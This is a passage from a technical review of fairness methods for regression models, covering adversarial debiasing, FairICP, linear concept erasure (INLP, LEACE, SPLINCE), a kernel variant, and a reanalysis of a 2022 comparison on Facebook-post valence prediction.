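The two aims don't always conflict. Han and colleagues say that ignoring the target led to worse results in classifying tweets as happy or sad. But on the standard version of that dataset, a method with several adversaries that ignore the target had the best combined score for accuracy and fairness of the eight debiasing methods, though four others were within half a point. The test tweets are evenly split between the two dialects within each mood, so dialect and mood are independent. When the attribute and the target are independent, any predictor that satisfies equalized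 odds also satisfies demographic parity. Salary data rarely meet this condition, because men's and women's salaries are usually distributed differently.

### What a least-squares adversary misses

The guarantee for continuous attributes requires an adversary that estimates the whole distribution of the attribute. An ordinary regression model with squared error, the obvious choice for age, estimates only the average. As *A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning* points out, this adversary can no longer use the predictions to reduce its error once the average of the attribute is the same at every prediction.

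Suppose an insurer quotes half its customers $400 and the other half $800. The customers quoted $400 are spread evenly between the ages of 40 and 50, and those quoted $800 between 20 and 70. The average age is 45 in both groups, so the adversary's best prediction is 45 at either price, and its error is the same as it would be without the price. But the price still depends on age, since everyone under 40 or over 50 is quoted $800, while five-sixths of the customers between those ages are quoted $400.

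Zhang and colleagues describe a least-squares adversary as one whose output is a normal distribution with a fixed variance. Its mean can change with the prediction but its width can't, and in the example only the width of the age distribution changes. An adversary that estimated the full distribution of ages would use a narrow distribution at $400 and a wide one at $800. Its average log loss would be 3.11, compared with 3.53 if it did not use the price, so training would continue to change the prices to reduce this pattern.

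This problem doesn't affect binary attributes, because the average of a variable coded 0 and 1 is the share of 1s, which determines the whole distribution. The problem therefore depends on whether the *attribute* is continuous. For example, a least-squares adversary can be adequate for making salary predictions independent of gender but not of age.

A linear adversary misses even more dependence on the attribute. Zhang and colleagues note that if the adversary is a linear function of the prediction and the target, successful training guarantees only that the prediction has no linear relationship with the attribute after adjusting for the target. In the Gaussian example, if E₁ is +1 or −1 instead of normal, the predictor X − A/2 badly violates equalized odds, but its output still doesn't improve a linear adversary's estimate of the attribute beyond what the target provides.

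Zhang and colleagues used a linear adversary in their only experiment with a continuous target and a continuous attribute. The model completed analogies such as "he is to she as doctor is to what?" by predicting the vector of numbers that represents the missing word. The protected attribute was how far the correct word's vector points along a "gender direction", which was computed from pairs of male and female words. Without debiasing, the closest completion for "doctor" was "nurse", and others included "nanny", "fiancée" and "maid". Adversarial training kept "nurse" first but replaced the other three with words such as "obstetrician", "pediatrician" and "surgeon".

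The model had one adjustable vector, which set the direction it removed from its predictions. Training moved this vector towards the gender direction, but the two were still about 55 degrees apart at the end. The completions that Zhang and colleagues offer as evidence of success show little about how much gender information remained.

### Several adversaries

A single adversary may predict the attribute from one clue, such as a few characteristic words in a Facebook post, and the predictor can then remove that clue and keep the others. In 2021, Han, Baldwin and Cohn proposed diverse adversarial training to address this. It trains several adversaries on the same representation, with a penalty that pushes each pair towards orthogonality. Two linear adversaries are orthogonal when the dot product of their weight vectors is zero, so they use different directions of the representation to predict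 the attribute.

In Han and colleagues' regression experiments, the additional adversaries made little difference. For the emotional tone of Facebook posts, predictions had a correlation of 0.694 with the true ratings using one adversary and 0.690 using several. The correlation differed between men and women by 0.142 with one adversary and 0.143 with several. For emotional intensity, the correlation was 0.67 with either method, and the gap in root mean squared error was 0.09 with one adversary and 0.07 with several. That reduction in the gap is much smaller than the variation between runs.

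Adding more adversaries would not solve the insurer's problem either. They search more of the representation, but if each one estimates only the average age, they all miss a difference in spread.

### Adversaries that look for any correlation

Instead of reconstructing the attribute, an adversary can estimate the maximal correlation between the attribute and the prediction. The one in *A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning* consists of two neural networks: f, which transforms the prediction, and g, which transforms the attribute. The method rescales their outputs to have mean 0 and variance 1 in each batch, so that the average product is a correlation. The predictor then minimises

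L_P + λ · average of f(Ŷ)g(A)

while f and g maximise the average product. The networks f and g take several steps for each step of the predictor, to keep the estimate of the correlation up to date.

This adversary would detect the insurer's pricing pattern. If g outputs one value for ages 40 to 50 and another for all other ages, its output has a correlation of 0.82 with price.

An application to French motor insurance exposed a problem with debiasing only the last stage of a model. Actuaries often train separate models to condense many facts about the car and the neighbourhood into two risk scores, which a final model combines with the policyholder's details. If the car score mixes gender with real information about risk, an adversary acting on a linear final model can only reduce the weight on that score, which discards useful information too. The proposed alternative is to train the networks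 that produce the scores together with the predictor and the adversary.

In the regression test, the models predicted the cost of damage claims, and the adversary enforced demographic parity for a binary attribute. Training all the components together gave more accurate predictions than training in two stages at every level of fairness. With the strongest penalty, the two-stage version's deviance ratio, a measure of fit, fell below −40. On the usual definition, predicting the average cost for everyone gives a ratio of zero and satisfies demographic parity. The two-stage result therefore reflects a failure of training and is little evidence of how much accuracy must be given up for fairness.

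This experiment doesn't test the method's main theoretical advantage, because a simpler adversary can also handle a binary attribute. The experiment with a continuous attribute, the policyholder's longitude and latitude, used a classification model to predict whether someone would make a claim. As the penalty increased, the predictions varied less between regions.

The equalized-odds version is harder to use in regression because it needs a separate pair of networks for each value of the target. This was feasible for the number of claims, where policyholders were grouped into those with none (87.7%), one (10.4%) and two or more (1.9%). Enforcing demographic parity reduced the differences mainly among policyholders with no claims, while the equalized-odds version reduced them in all three groups. Claim costs would have to be binned, which has the drawbacks described earlier.

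### Shuffling the attribute

A third kind of adversary, introduced by Romano, Bates and Candès in 2020, compares the real data with a fake version built to satisfy equalized odds. The fake version keeps each person's prediction and true target but replaces the protected attribute with a random draw from its estimated distribution among people with that target. Because the draw doesn't depend on the prediction, the fake attribute is independent of the prediction given the target. The adversary, here called a discriminator, receives a prediction, a target and an attribute, and estimates the probability that the attribute is real. If even an ideal discriminator does no better than chance, the real data satisfy equalized odds too.

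Such a discriminator can detect more than differences in averages. Suppose all the insurer's customers have the same true cost, so the fake data just shuffle their ages. A fifth of the shuffled records would combine a price of $400 with an age below 40 or above 50. The real data contain no such records, so the discriminator can learn to recognise them.

The difficulty is estimating the distribution of the attribute given the target, especially for several attributes at once. Lai and Guan (2024), in *Flexible Fairness Learning via Inverse Conditional Permutation*, avoid this with a method called FairICP. They shuffle the real attributes between people, and choose each possible shuffle π with a probability proportional to

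q(y₁ | a_π(1)) × q(y₂ | a_π(2)) × … × q(yₙ | a_π(n))

where a_π(i) is the attribute that person i receives and q is the estimated density of the target given the attribute. By Bayes' theorem, this gives the same probabilities as using the density of the attribute given the target, because the remaining factors are the same for every shuffle. But the target is a single number, so its distribution is much easier to estimate, even when the attribute combines race, sex and age.

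Suppose salaries average $40,000 at age 30 and $60,000 at age 60, and are normally distributed at each age with a standard deviation of $10,000. If the data contain only a 30-year-old who earns $40,000 and a 60-year-old who earns $60,000, the method swaps their ages with a probability of 1.8%. If the 30-year-old earns $49,000 and the 60-year-old earns $51,000, the probability is 40%. The method therefore mostly swaps attributes between people whose salaries make the swap plausible, and it needs no bins or exact matches.

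Lai and Guan prove that if the predictor satisfies equalized odds, the real and shuffled data have the same distribution. The reverse holds only approximately, with an error that vanishes as the sample grows. Both results assume the correct density q. In simulations with 500 training examples and a continuous target, FairICP came close to a version that used the true density. Romano and colleagues' method fell further behind as the number of attributes grew from one to ten.

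The strongest regression evidence for FairICP comes from the US crime data, where the target and the protected attributes are all continuous. Lai and Guan trained neural networks on 100 random splits of the data, protecting either the percentage of Black residents alone or the percentages of Black, Hispanic and Asian residents together. They tuned the methods to reach similar levels of fairness. They measured violations of equalized odds with the kernel partial correlation (KPC), which is 0 when equalized odds holds and 1 when the target and the attributes together determine the prediction.

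| Method | One attribute: MSE | One attribute: KPC | Three attributes: MSE | Three attributes: KPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.340 | 0.130 | 0.340 | 0.259 |
| FairICP | 0.386 | 0.016 | 0.418 | 0.054 |
| Maximal correlation (Mary and colleagues) | 0.386 | 0.026 | 0.596 | 0.068 |
| Resampled attributes (Romano and colleagues) | 0.402 | 0.023 | 0.621 | 0.058 |

These errors are much larger than those Xi and Yu report for the same data, probably because the target's scale differs.

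FairICP has only a small advantage with one attribute, but with three, its error is about 30% lower than those of the other two debiasing methods. That comparison somewhat favors FairICP, because Mary and colleagues didn't design their penalty for several attributes, and Lai and Guan had to average it over the three. FairICP also leaves some unfairness. With three attributes, a test at the 5% level rejected equalized odds in 37% of the splits, compared with 100% without debiasing.

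The advantage doesn't extend to simpler problems. On the COMPAS classification task, with race and sex as binary attributes, a non-adversarial method that solves a series of weighted classification problems had slightly lower error than FairICP (40.0% vs. 40.2%) and lower KPC (0.002 vs. 0.008).

The inequality in the printed p-value formula points the wrong way for KPC, which matters to anyone implementing the test. The test computes a statistic on the real data and on many shuffled copies, and the formula counts the copies whose statistic is *at most* as large as the real one. That suits a statistic that falls as dependence increases, such as a prediction error, but KPC rises, so the formula would give the most unfair models the highest p-values. Lai and Guan's code presumably counts in the right direction, since on every dataset their test rejected equalized odds more often for the untreated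 model than for FairICP.

### Unstable training and tuning costs

Adversarial training has to keep two models in balance. If the adversary is too weak, defeating it is little evidence that the predictor is fair. Accuracy can also collapse if the pressure on the predictor is too strong, as it did for the claim costs. Zhang and colleagues call the method "hard to get right and often touchy", and say that poor settings make training diverge quickly.

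The method can also miss its target without diverging. In classification experiments on UCI Adult, they gave the adversary the true outcome to enforce equalized odds, but the trained models often ended up closer to demographic parity. To remedy this, they increased α in proportion to the square root of the step count and shrank the predictor's step size in inverse proportion to the step count.

With these changes, the gap between men and women fell from 6.7 to 0.5 percentage points in the false positive rate and from 8.3 to 1.1 points in the false negative rate. Overall accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%. But the gap in false negative rates narrowed almost entirely because the rate for men rose from 37% to 43%, while the rate for women barely changed.

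Results can also vary from run to run. When Han and colleagues classified tweets, the fairness score of the single-adversary method had a standard deviation of 1.75 points over five runs, the largest of any method they tested. With several adversaries, the standard deviation was 0.50 points. CENet was similarly unstable in regression.

Tuning adds to the computation required. Han and colleagues used 60 trials per dataset to search for λ between 0.001 and 1,000, and diverse adversarial training needed another 60 to set the orthogonality penalty. They used 40 trials for each of the methods that equalise losses, and reweighting needed no extra tuning. On a dataset as small as the Facebook posts, each trial takes little computation, but choosing among so many models on a small validation set makes it easier to pick one that did well by chance.

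The adversary also needs enough examples of each group. Han and colleagues warn that when some groups are rare, it can learn the attribute in a biased way, which limits how much the predictor can gain from defeating it. They saw signs of this in classification when they made the distribution of training tweets very uneven. Zhang and colleagues found that a simple adversary was enough for a binary target and attribute, but left open whether a complex predictor could defeat one too easily when the variables are continuous.

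Lai and Guan report that FairICP takes about as long to train as Romano and colleagues' method and slightly longer than the maximal-correlation penalty. They suggest replacing the discriminator with a kernel-based measure of the difference between the real and shuffled data. In *Kernel-based Equalized Odds*, Ni and Huo (2025) propose a related measure for learning fair representations, which quantifies violations of both demographic parity and equalized odds.

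## Removing the protected attribute by linear projection

Linear projection methods edit a network's representation after training, whereas adversarial methods change the whole network during training. Projection therefore doesn't require balancing the network against a second model.

### Iterative null-space projection

The best-known method of this kind is iterative null-space projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*. It has five steps:

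1. Train the network on the task as usual, and compute the representation h of every training example.
2. Fit a linear model w·h + b that predicts the protected attribute, such as a linear classifier for gender or a linear regression for age.
3. Project every h onto the null space of w, which is the set of vectors v with w·v = 0.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the projected data until a new linear model does no better than chance.
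5. Refit the final layer for the task on the projected representations, leaving the rest of the network as it is.

The projection subtracts the part of a vector x that lies along w:

x′ = x − (w·x / w·w) w

If w = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and x = (2, 1), then w·x = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so x′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The new score is w·x′ = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Every other projected vector also has a score of 0, so this linear model gives everybody the same output. The projected vectors all lie on one line, so the representation has lost one of its two dimensions. With a binary attribute or a single continuous one, each further round of projection removes one more dimension.

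One round is often not enough, because several directions can carry information about the same attribute. In the earlier Gaussian example, A is standardised age, the feature is X = A + E₁ and the target is Y = X + E₂. Suppose the representation is the pair (X, A). The best linear predictor of age is A itself, so w = (0, 1) and the first projection leaves (X, 0). But X has a correlation of 0.71 with age, so the second round removes X as well, which leaves nothing for predicting Y.

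Real representations have hundreds of dimensions, so the damage is less drastic, but INLP can remove many of those dimensions. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on word vectors and 300 on biographies encoded by BERT, a pretrained language model. They point out that an orthogonal projection is the least harmful way to remove what one linear model has found. Even so, 300 projections can do harm together.

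Steps 2 to 4 don't use the target, so a continuous target creates no repeated-value problem. In the last step, the final layer becomes an ordinary regression. Han and colleagues could therefore apply INLP without proxy labels to their Facebook posts, where it did better than the more complex methods.

### Removing the attribute within classes

Ravfogel and colleagues warn that a linear model may fail to predict gender across a whole dataset and still predict it within one group, such as nurses. Because equal opportunity concerns people who share a true outcome, they propose fitting the gender classifier in each round only on examples from one randomly chosen class, then projecting the whole dataset.

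They used the refinement in both of their fair-classification experiments. In the first, which predicted people's professions from their biographies, it cut the typical gap in true positive rates between women and men from 18.4 to 9.5 percentage points, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. The second classified tweets as happy or sad, varying the association between mood and dialect. When 80% of the happy tweets were in African American English, the gap between dialects fell from 45 to 15 points, but accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. With an even split, the gap fell only from 19 to 16 points and accuracy from 76% to 75%. The untreated model became more accurate as the association grew, so some of the accuracy lost in the uneven case must have come from using dialect to predict mood.

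In regression, the refinement needs bins, and again wide bins hide differences while narrow ones contain few examples. Having few examples is a bigger problem here than in reweighting. A quartile of 2,300 posts contains about 575 posts, while the standard version of BERT represents each text in 768 dimensions. With fewer examples than dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate two groups perfectly, even if the group labels are random. Much of what each round removed would therefore be noise.

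### What linear guarding means for a regression model

The aim of INLP is linear guarding, the state in which no linear model can predict the protected attribute from the representation better than chance. *LEACE* (2023) proves that, for a categorical attribute, this is equivalent to each of three other conditions:

- The average representation is the same in every group.
- Every dimension of the representation has zero covariance with the attribute.
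- Every linear model has the same average output in every group.

The last of these follows from the first, because the average of w·h + b over a group is w times the group's average h, plus b. So a linear regression on a linearly guarded representation predicts the same average salary for women as for men.

This is much weaker than demographic parity, which requires the whole distributions to match. Suppose a model predicts $50,000 for every man, $49,000 for 90% of women and $59,000 for the other 10%. Both groups average $50,000, but if they are the same size, guessing "woman" whenever the prediction is below $49,500 and "man" otherwise is right 95% of the time. The theorem still holds, because "better than chance" there means a lower value of a convex loss, such as squared error or cross-entropy, rather than higher accuracy.

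*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) describes a further weakness in classification. If four clusters of points lie one in each quadrant of a plane, with women in two opposite quadrants and men in the other two, no linear model can predict gender from the coordinates. But a classifier with four classes can identify the quadrant, which determines gender. The linear scores themselves are harmless, but choosing the largest one leaks gender. A regression model skips that step and outputs its linear score directly. Sorting the predictions into pay bands adds a similar step, and in the salary example a band boundary at $49,500 would reveal most people's gender.

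For a continuous attribute such as age, linear guarding means only that predictions have zero correlation with age. Predictions could still be high for the youngest and oldest people and low for everyone in between.

Linear guarding also does not constrain prediction errors. Suppose a guarded model's salary predictions follow the same normal distribution for women and men, with an average of $50,000 and a standard deviation of $10,000. Each true salary equals the prediction plus a normally distributed error that is independent of the prediction and has a standard deviation of $5,000 for women and $15,000 for men.

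| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Root mean squared error | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| Pearson correlation with true salary | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Average prediction for people who earn $60,000 | $58,000 | $53,100 |

This model satisfies even full demographic parity, but it has a large gap in error, a Pearson gap of 0.34 and a clear violation of equalized odds.

If the groups' true averages differ, equal average predictions must be wrong for at least one group. Suppose women earn $50,000 on average and men $60,000. With equally large groups, the least-squares fit gives both an average prediction of $55,000, which is $5,000 too high for women and $5,000 too low for men. If only a tenth of the employees are women, the average prediction rises to $59,000, and the errors are $9,000 for women and $1,000 for men. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) warns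 that, under demographic parity, the overall error can look small while a minority group bears a large one. Equal averages do not force these errors when the target is independent of the attribute.

Whether the shift is a distortion or a correction depends on whether the recorded salaries are fair. The shift does not change the Pearson gap in either case, so if INLP narrows that gap, the cause must be something other than the equal averages it guarantees.

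### One projection instead of many

Because removing the attribute linearly is equivalent to making the group averages equal, a method can equalize the averages directly. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) do this in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* by subtracting one group's average representation from the other's and projecting along the difference. The averages coincide after this single mean projection, whereas INLP needed 10 to 15 rounds to remove gender from the same word vectors. INLP's usual classifier, a support vector machine, sets the direction mainly from points near the boundary between the groups.

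The two methods led to similar accuracy in predicting professions from BERT representations (74.7% for INLP and 75.2% for mean projection). Surprisingly, INLP raised the correlation between word-vector similarity and human judgements of similarity from 0.373 to 0.489, whereas mean projection left it unchanged. But when Haghighatkhah and colleagues followed mean projection with random projections, they got the same improvement. Some of INLP's effects therefore come from having fewer dimensions and are unrelated to the attribute.

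For a continuous attribute A, the vector c = Cov(h, A) replaces the difference in averages. Its entries are the covariances of A with each dimension of h, and removing the component of h along c makes them all zero.

The method called LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) goes further and finds the smallest change, in average squared distance, that achieves linear guarding. For a single attribute, its formula reduces to

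h′ = h − c (Â − Ā) / Var(Â)

where Â is the best linear prediction of the attribute from h, and Ā is the attribute's average. In other words, one predicts age from the representation, then subtracts from each dimension whatever a regression on that predicted age explains. The formula uses the predicted age and not the real one, so an insurer doesn't need to know customers' ages to apply it. For continuous attributes, the guarantee covers only squared-error loss.

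LEACE removes far fewer dimensions than INLP. When *LEACE* compared the two methods at removing information about 18 parts of speech from BERT, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, while INLP deleted 360 in 20 rounds and still left some linear information behind.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLINCE, called SPLICE in an earlier version. It makes the smallest change for which Cov(h′, A) = 0 and Cov(h′, Y) = Cov(h, Y), where the second condition is added to protect the task. The target can be continuous, so it does not need to be binned. Both conditions can be met unless the directions to delete overlap with those to preserve, as when the two covariance vectors are parallel.

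The table shows the results of applying all four methods to the representation (X, A) from the Gaussian example. The original final layer predicts X, with a mean squared error (MSE) of 1.

| Method | New representation | Average squared change | MSE, original final layer | MSE, refitted final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Projection along c | ((X − A)/2, (A − X)/2) | 2.5 | 2.25 | 2 |
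| LEACE | (X − A, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| SPLINCE | (2(X − A), X − A) | 4 | 3 | 2 |

After refitting, the last three methods give the same predictor, X − A. Holstege and colleagues prove that if two projections delete the same directions, refitting a linear model without regularisation gives identical predictions. For least squares, the result is the best linear predictor that is uncorrelated with the attribute. The choice among these methods therefore makes no difference to an ordinary regression with a refitted final layer. It can matter if the refit penalises large weights, as is common with small datasets, or if there is no refit.

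INLP removes additional directions, so its training error after a least-squares refit cannot be lower than that of the other three. It may still have lower error on new data, because a model with fewer dimensions is less prone to overfitting.

The price of making predictions uncorrelated with the attribute also has a simple formula. If Ŷ is the original least-squares prediction, the mean squared error rises by

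Cov(Ŷ, A)² / Var(Â)

In the example, the increase is 1²/1 = 1, so the error rises from 1 to 2. If the representation contained only X, the best linear prediction of age would be X/2, with a variance of 1/2, and the error would rise by 2, to 3, the same as predicting the average for everyone. For a given covariance between predictions and age, removal raises the error less when the representation predicts age more accurately, because the model can then subtract age from its other features without discarding them.

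SPLINCE does badly with the original final layer, although it was designed to preserve task performance. The removal leaves only X − A, which SPLINCE has to double to restore the covariance with Y, so its predictions overshoot. If the final layer comes from an unregularised least-squares fit, LEACE gives the best uncorrelated predictor without refitting, and SPLINCE can at best match it on the training data.

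The evidence for SPLINCE comes from other settings. When Holstege and colleagues refitted regularised classifiers, SPLINCE was more accurate than LEACE if the task and the attribute were strongly associated. They also tested language models without refitting, trying to remove gender stereotypes (plumbers are men) while keeping facts (waiters are men). In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit increase in a word's factual link to men originally multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 15.7. The multiplier fell to 12.1 after LEACE and rose to 24.3 after SPLINCE, which means SPLINCE kept the factual link but exaggerated it.

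Refitting a classifier can undo some of the gain in fairness. In *LEACE*, erasing gender cut the typical gap in true positive rates between women and men across professions from 19.8 to 8.4 percentage points with the original classifier. Refitting the classifier raised accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1%, but the gap went back up to 15.8 points. Both classifiers used linearly guarded representations, so one can infer little about equal opportunity from linear guarding alone.

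### What remains among people with the same outcome

He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this problem is unavoidable when a binary task and a binary attribute are associated. If a linear score has the same average in both groups among people with the same true outcome, and is higher on average for people with a "yes" outcome, then the group with the larger share of "yes" outcomes must have a higher overall average. Linear guarding rules out such a difference. A representation that keeps a linear signal for the task can therefore be guarded across the whole population or within each class, but not both.

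The formula from the Gaussian example gives a version of this for regression. Linear guarding makes Cov(Ŷ, A) zero, so the covariance that remains after a linear adjustment for the target is

−Cov(Ŷ, Y) · Cov(A, Y) / Var(Y)

This is nonzero whenever the predictions correlate with the target and the target correlates with the attribute. For X − A it is −1/3.

He et al. measured how much information about the protected attribute remains after projection, using 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute was whether the image showed a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. They scored each attack by how often it ranked an image with a tube above one without, among patients with the same diagnosis, so random guessing would score 0.5.

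| | Original | LEACE | Within-class LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a collapsed lung, linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Finding the tube, best attack | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Finding the tube, linear attack | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

After LEACE, a linear model performed exactly at chance on the data used for the removal, so a routine check would have found no leakage. But an attacker who knew the diagnosis could still detect the tube fairly well. Most of this leakage was non-linear, which LEACE isn't designed to remove, and the theorem applies only to the smaller linear part. In photographs of faces, the best attack still scored 0.860 to 0.900 on average across 85 pairs of attributes and four image models.

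SPLINCE does not avoid the conflict, because it preserves the covariance with the task. If the protected attribute is associated with the task, some linear information about the attribute always remains within the classes.

The alternative from He and colleagues, in the last column, removes the linear information within each class but allows a difference between the groups overall. It recovered three-quarters of the accuracy that the linear lung model had lost, with about the same leakage. It helped only for strongly associated pairs, and did slightly worse than LEACE for weakly associated pairs of face attributes. There were also only about 100 images of the rarest combination, a tube without a collapsed lung, from which to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions.

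Their method needs classes, so a continuous target would again have to be binned. Using LEACE to erase only the part of the attribute that the target does not linearly predict avoids this. In the Gaussian example, that part is A − Y/3. Erasing it from (X, A) and refitting gives 1.2(X − A/2), the predictor that satisfied equalized odds. With other distributions, this approach, like any linear adjustment, could leave strong nonlinear dependence even when the measured linear dependence is zero.

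### What a non-linear model can still find

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on vectors for words that lean male or female. Before removal, a linear classifier identified the gender perfectly. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3%, but a neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. In Haghighatkhah and colleagues' version of the test, such a network reached 81.6% after mean projection, so removing fewer directions did not leave more gender information for the network to use.

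Results from other attackers are inconsistent. Ravfogel and colleagues report that a support vector machine with a radial kernel, a standard non-linear classifier, did no better than chance after INLP. Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, used the same kind of classifier on the same word lists and got 94.4% accuracy. Differences in the classifier's settings may explain the discrepancy. One attacker's failure to recover the protected attribute is therefore poor evidence that the information is gone.

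A neural network could still recover the protected attribute after a linear projection, but how much this matters depends on what follows the projection. If only a linear final layer follows, the groups are still guaranteed to have equal average predictions, though their predictions may differ in spread or shape. If more non-linear layers follow, the guarantee no longer applies to the output. *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* (2024) observes that linear projections still seem to work well in practice with non-linear predictors.

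Iskander and colleagues generalise INLP by replacing its linear classifier with a small neural network f. Each round moves every vector towards the boundary where f cannot tell the groups apart:

x′ = x − f(x) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

If f is linear, this is the INLP projection. When tested, it cut the radial classifier's accuracy to 69.9%, a large improvement but still well above chance. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that earlier non-linear methods generally offer limited guarantees of complete removal.

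Thorough non-linear removal can also substantially reduce accuracy on the main task. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports tests on tweets with different degrees of association between mood and the writer's race. With balanced data, reducing the accuracy of predicting race to 55% lowered accuracy on mood from 75.4% to 74.5%. At the strongest association, mood accuracy fell from 72.4% to 57.8%. Part of that loss came from reducing race accuracy from 65% to 55%, which left the gap in true positive rates unchanged at 9.2 percentage points.

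### A kernel version for continuous attributes

*Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods* (Störck, Hinder and Hammer, 2026) extends INLP to non-linear relationships in a way that suits regression. The method uses a kernel, which is a function that measures how similar two people's data are. The paper uses the radial kernel k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as the inputs move apart. This kernel equals the dot product of two much longer feature vectors that contain non-linear functions of the original inputs. A linear projection of those vectors can therefore remove non-linear information about the attribute.

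The vectors for this kernel are infinitely long, but n people span at most n dimensions of the space, which makes the calculation possible:

1. Compute the n × n matrix K of similarities between all pairs of people.
2. Factor it as K = GGᵀ. Each row of G then represents one person by n numbers, and the dot products of the rows reproduce the similarities.
3. Predict the protected attribute p from G by ridge regression, which penalises large weights: w = Gᵀ(K + αI)⁻¹p.
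4. Project every row of G onto the null space of w, and recompute K.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for a chosen number of rounds, then train a kernel regression for the target on the final K.

G has as many columns as there are people, so without the penalty α, the regression could typically reproduce everyone's age exactly, including the noise. Störck and colleagues found that a larger α made each round change the predictions more. They suggest using a small α and adjusting the number of rounds to control how much information is removed.

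They also show how to skip G and update the similarities directly. If p̂ᵢ is the ridge prediction of person i's attribute, the update amounts to

K′ᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ − p̂ᵢ p̂ⱼ / (w·w)

Ages are measured relative to their average. The projection makes two people less similar if their predicted ages are both above average, and more similar if their predicted ages are on opposite sides of it. A matching transformation is applied to new people. As a result, the final regression relies less on people close in age to the person whose outcome it predicts.

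Neither the target nor the attribute has to be categorical, and any method that works from a kernel matrix can use the result. On income data, the kernel version kept improving fairness after linear removal had stopped doing so. But the method doesn't optimise any particular definition of fairness, and it can't be optimised for equalized odds because it does not use the target.

The method also needs a lot of computation and memory. Each round takes a number of operations proportional to n³, although an approximation reduces this. The matrix for 100,000 people would fill about 80 gigabytes. Störck and colleagues used income data from Montana alone to keep the computation manageable.

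When the protected attribute is continuous, such as age, ridge regression estimates only its average for people with given features, so the method has the same limitation as the least-squares adversary. It would miss the insurer's pricing pattern, in which customers at both prices had an average age of 45 but very different spreads. But the algorithm accepts several attributes at once, so one could add the squared distance from age 45 as a second attribute. Its average is about 8 for customers quoted $400 and 208 for those quoted $800, a difference the method could detect and remove.

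## The 2022 comparison on Facebook posts

In November 2022, Han and colleagues published a comparison of debiasing methods on one regression task, predicting the valence of Facebook posts (how negative or positive their tone is). INLP performed best, ahead of adversarial training and the methods that equalise losses. They concluded that simple linear debiasing outperforms more complex methods on this task. They called the regression experiments preliminary, and most of their paper is about classification.

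### The posts and the models

Preoţiuc-Pietro, Schwartz and colleagues (2016) collected the posts for *Modelling Valence and Arousal in Facebook posts*. The writers were users of a Facebook app who had agreed to share their posts for research. The sample was stratified by gender and age, with at most two posts per person. Two raters with training in psychology scored each post's valence from 1 (very negative) through 5 (neutral) to 9 (very positive). They separately scored its arousal, or emotional intensity, from 1 to 9. The regression target is the average of the two raters' scores. For example, a post about the birth of a baby boy averaged 7.5 for valence and 2 for arousal. The raters' valence scores had a correlation of 0.77, and women's posts scored higher than men's at almost every age.

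Han and colleagues used 2,883 of the 2,895 rated posts, 51% of them written by men. They fed 768-number vectors from BERT into a small network with one hidden layer of 200 units, and trained only that network. BERT was a standard choice then but is far weaker than current language models. Methods that need classes used four quantile bins, and INLP used 200 linear regressors. They report using five-fold cross-validation, which splits the posts into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four.

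Their measure of accuracy is the Pearson correlation between predicted and true valence, multiplied by 100. Fairness is 100 minus the Pearson gap between men and women, on the same scale. They chose each method's settings by DTO, the distance to an ideal model that scores 100 on both:

DTO = √[(100 − accuracy)² + (100 − fairness)²]

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations.

| Method | Accuracy | Fairness | DTO |
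|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 63.38 ± 2.48 | 85.18 ± 0.40 | 39.50 |
| Reweighting | 63.69 ± 1.50 | 84.73 ± 0.91 | 39.39 |
| INLP | 70.46 ± 0.00 | 88.54 ± 0.00 | 31.68 |
| One adversary | 69.41 ± 0.39 | 85.81 ± 0.33 | 33.72 |
| Several adversaries | 69.02 ± 0.85 | 85.66 ± 0.63 | 34.14 |
| FairBatch | 68.25 ± 1.47 | 85.18 ± 0.62 | 35.04 |
| EO_CLA | 65.88 ± 0.89 | 85.05 ± 0.40 | 37.25 |
| EO_GLB | 65.37 ± 1.29 | 85.03 ± 0.39 | 37.73 |

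### Mostly a gain in accuracy

Every DTO value matches the one recomputed from the other two columns, to within rounding. The squared distance is the sum of an accuracy term and a fairness term, so each improvement can be split between the two. INLP lowers the squared distance from 1,561 to 1,004. Accuracy accounts for 468 of those 557 points (84%) and fairness for 88 (16%).

Choosing settings by DTO on this task mostly means choosing accurate models, because DTO squares the shortfalls in accuracy and fairness, which gives the larger one more weight. The untreated model is 36.6 points short of perfect accuracy but only 14.8 points short of perfect fairness. Near that model, one extra point of correlation therefore lowers DTO about two and a half times as much as one extra point of fairness.

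Accuracy accounts for an even larger share of the other methods' improvement in DTO. The share is 96% with one adversary and 100% with FairBatch, whose fairness score equals the untreated model's. Reweighting, EO_CLA and EO_GLB score slightly below the untreated model on fairness. Han and colleagues write that all the methods improve on the untreated model, which is true of accuracy and DTO but not of fairness. They also conclude that existing methods can substantially improve fairness in regression, but in this table only INLP improved it by more than a point.

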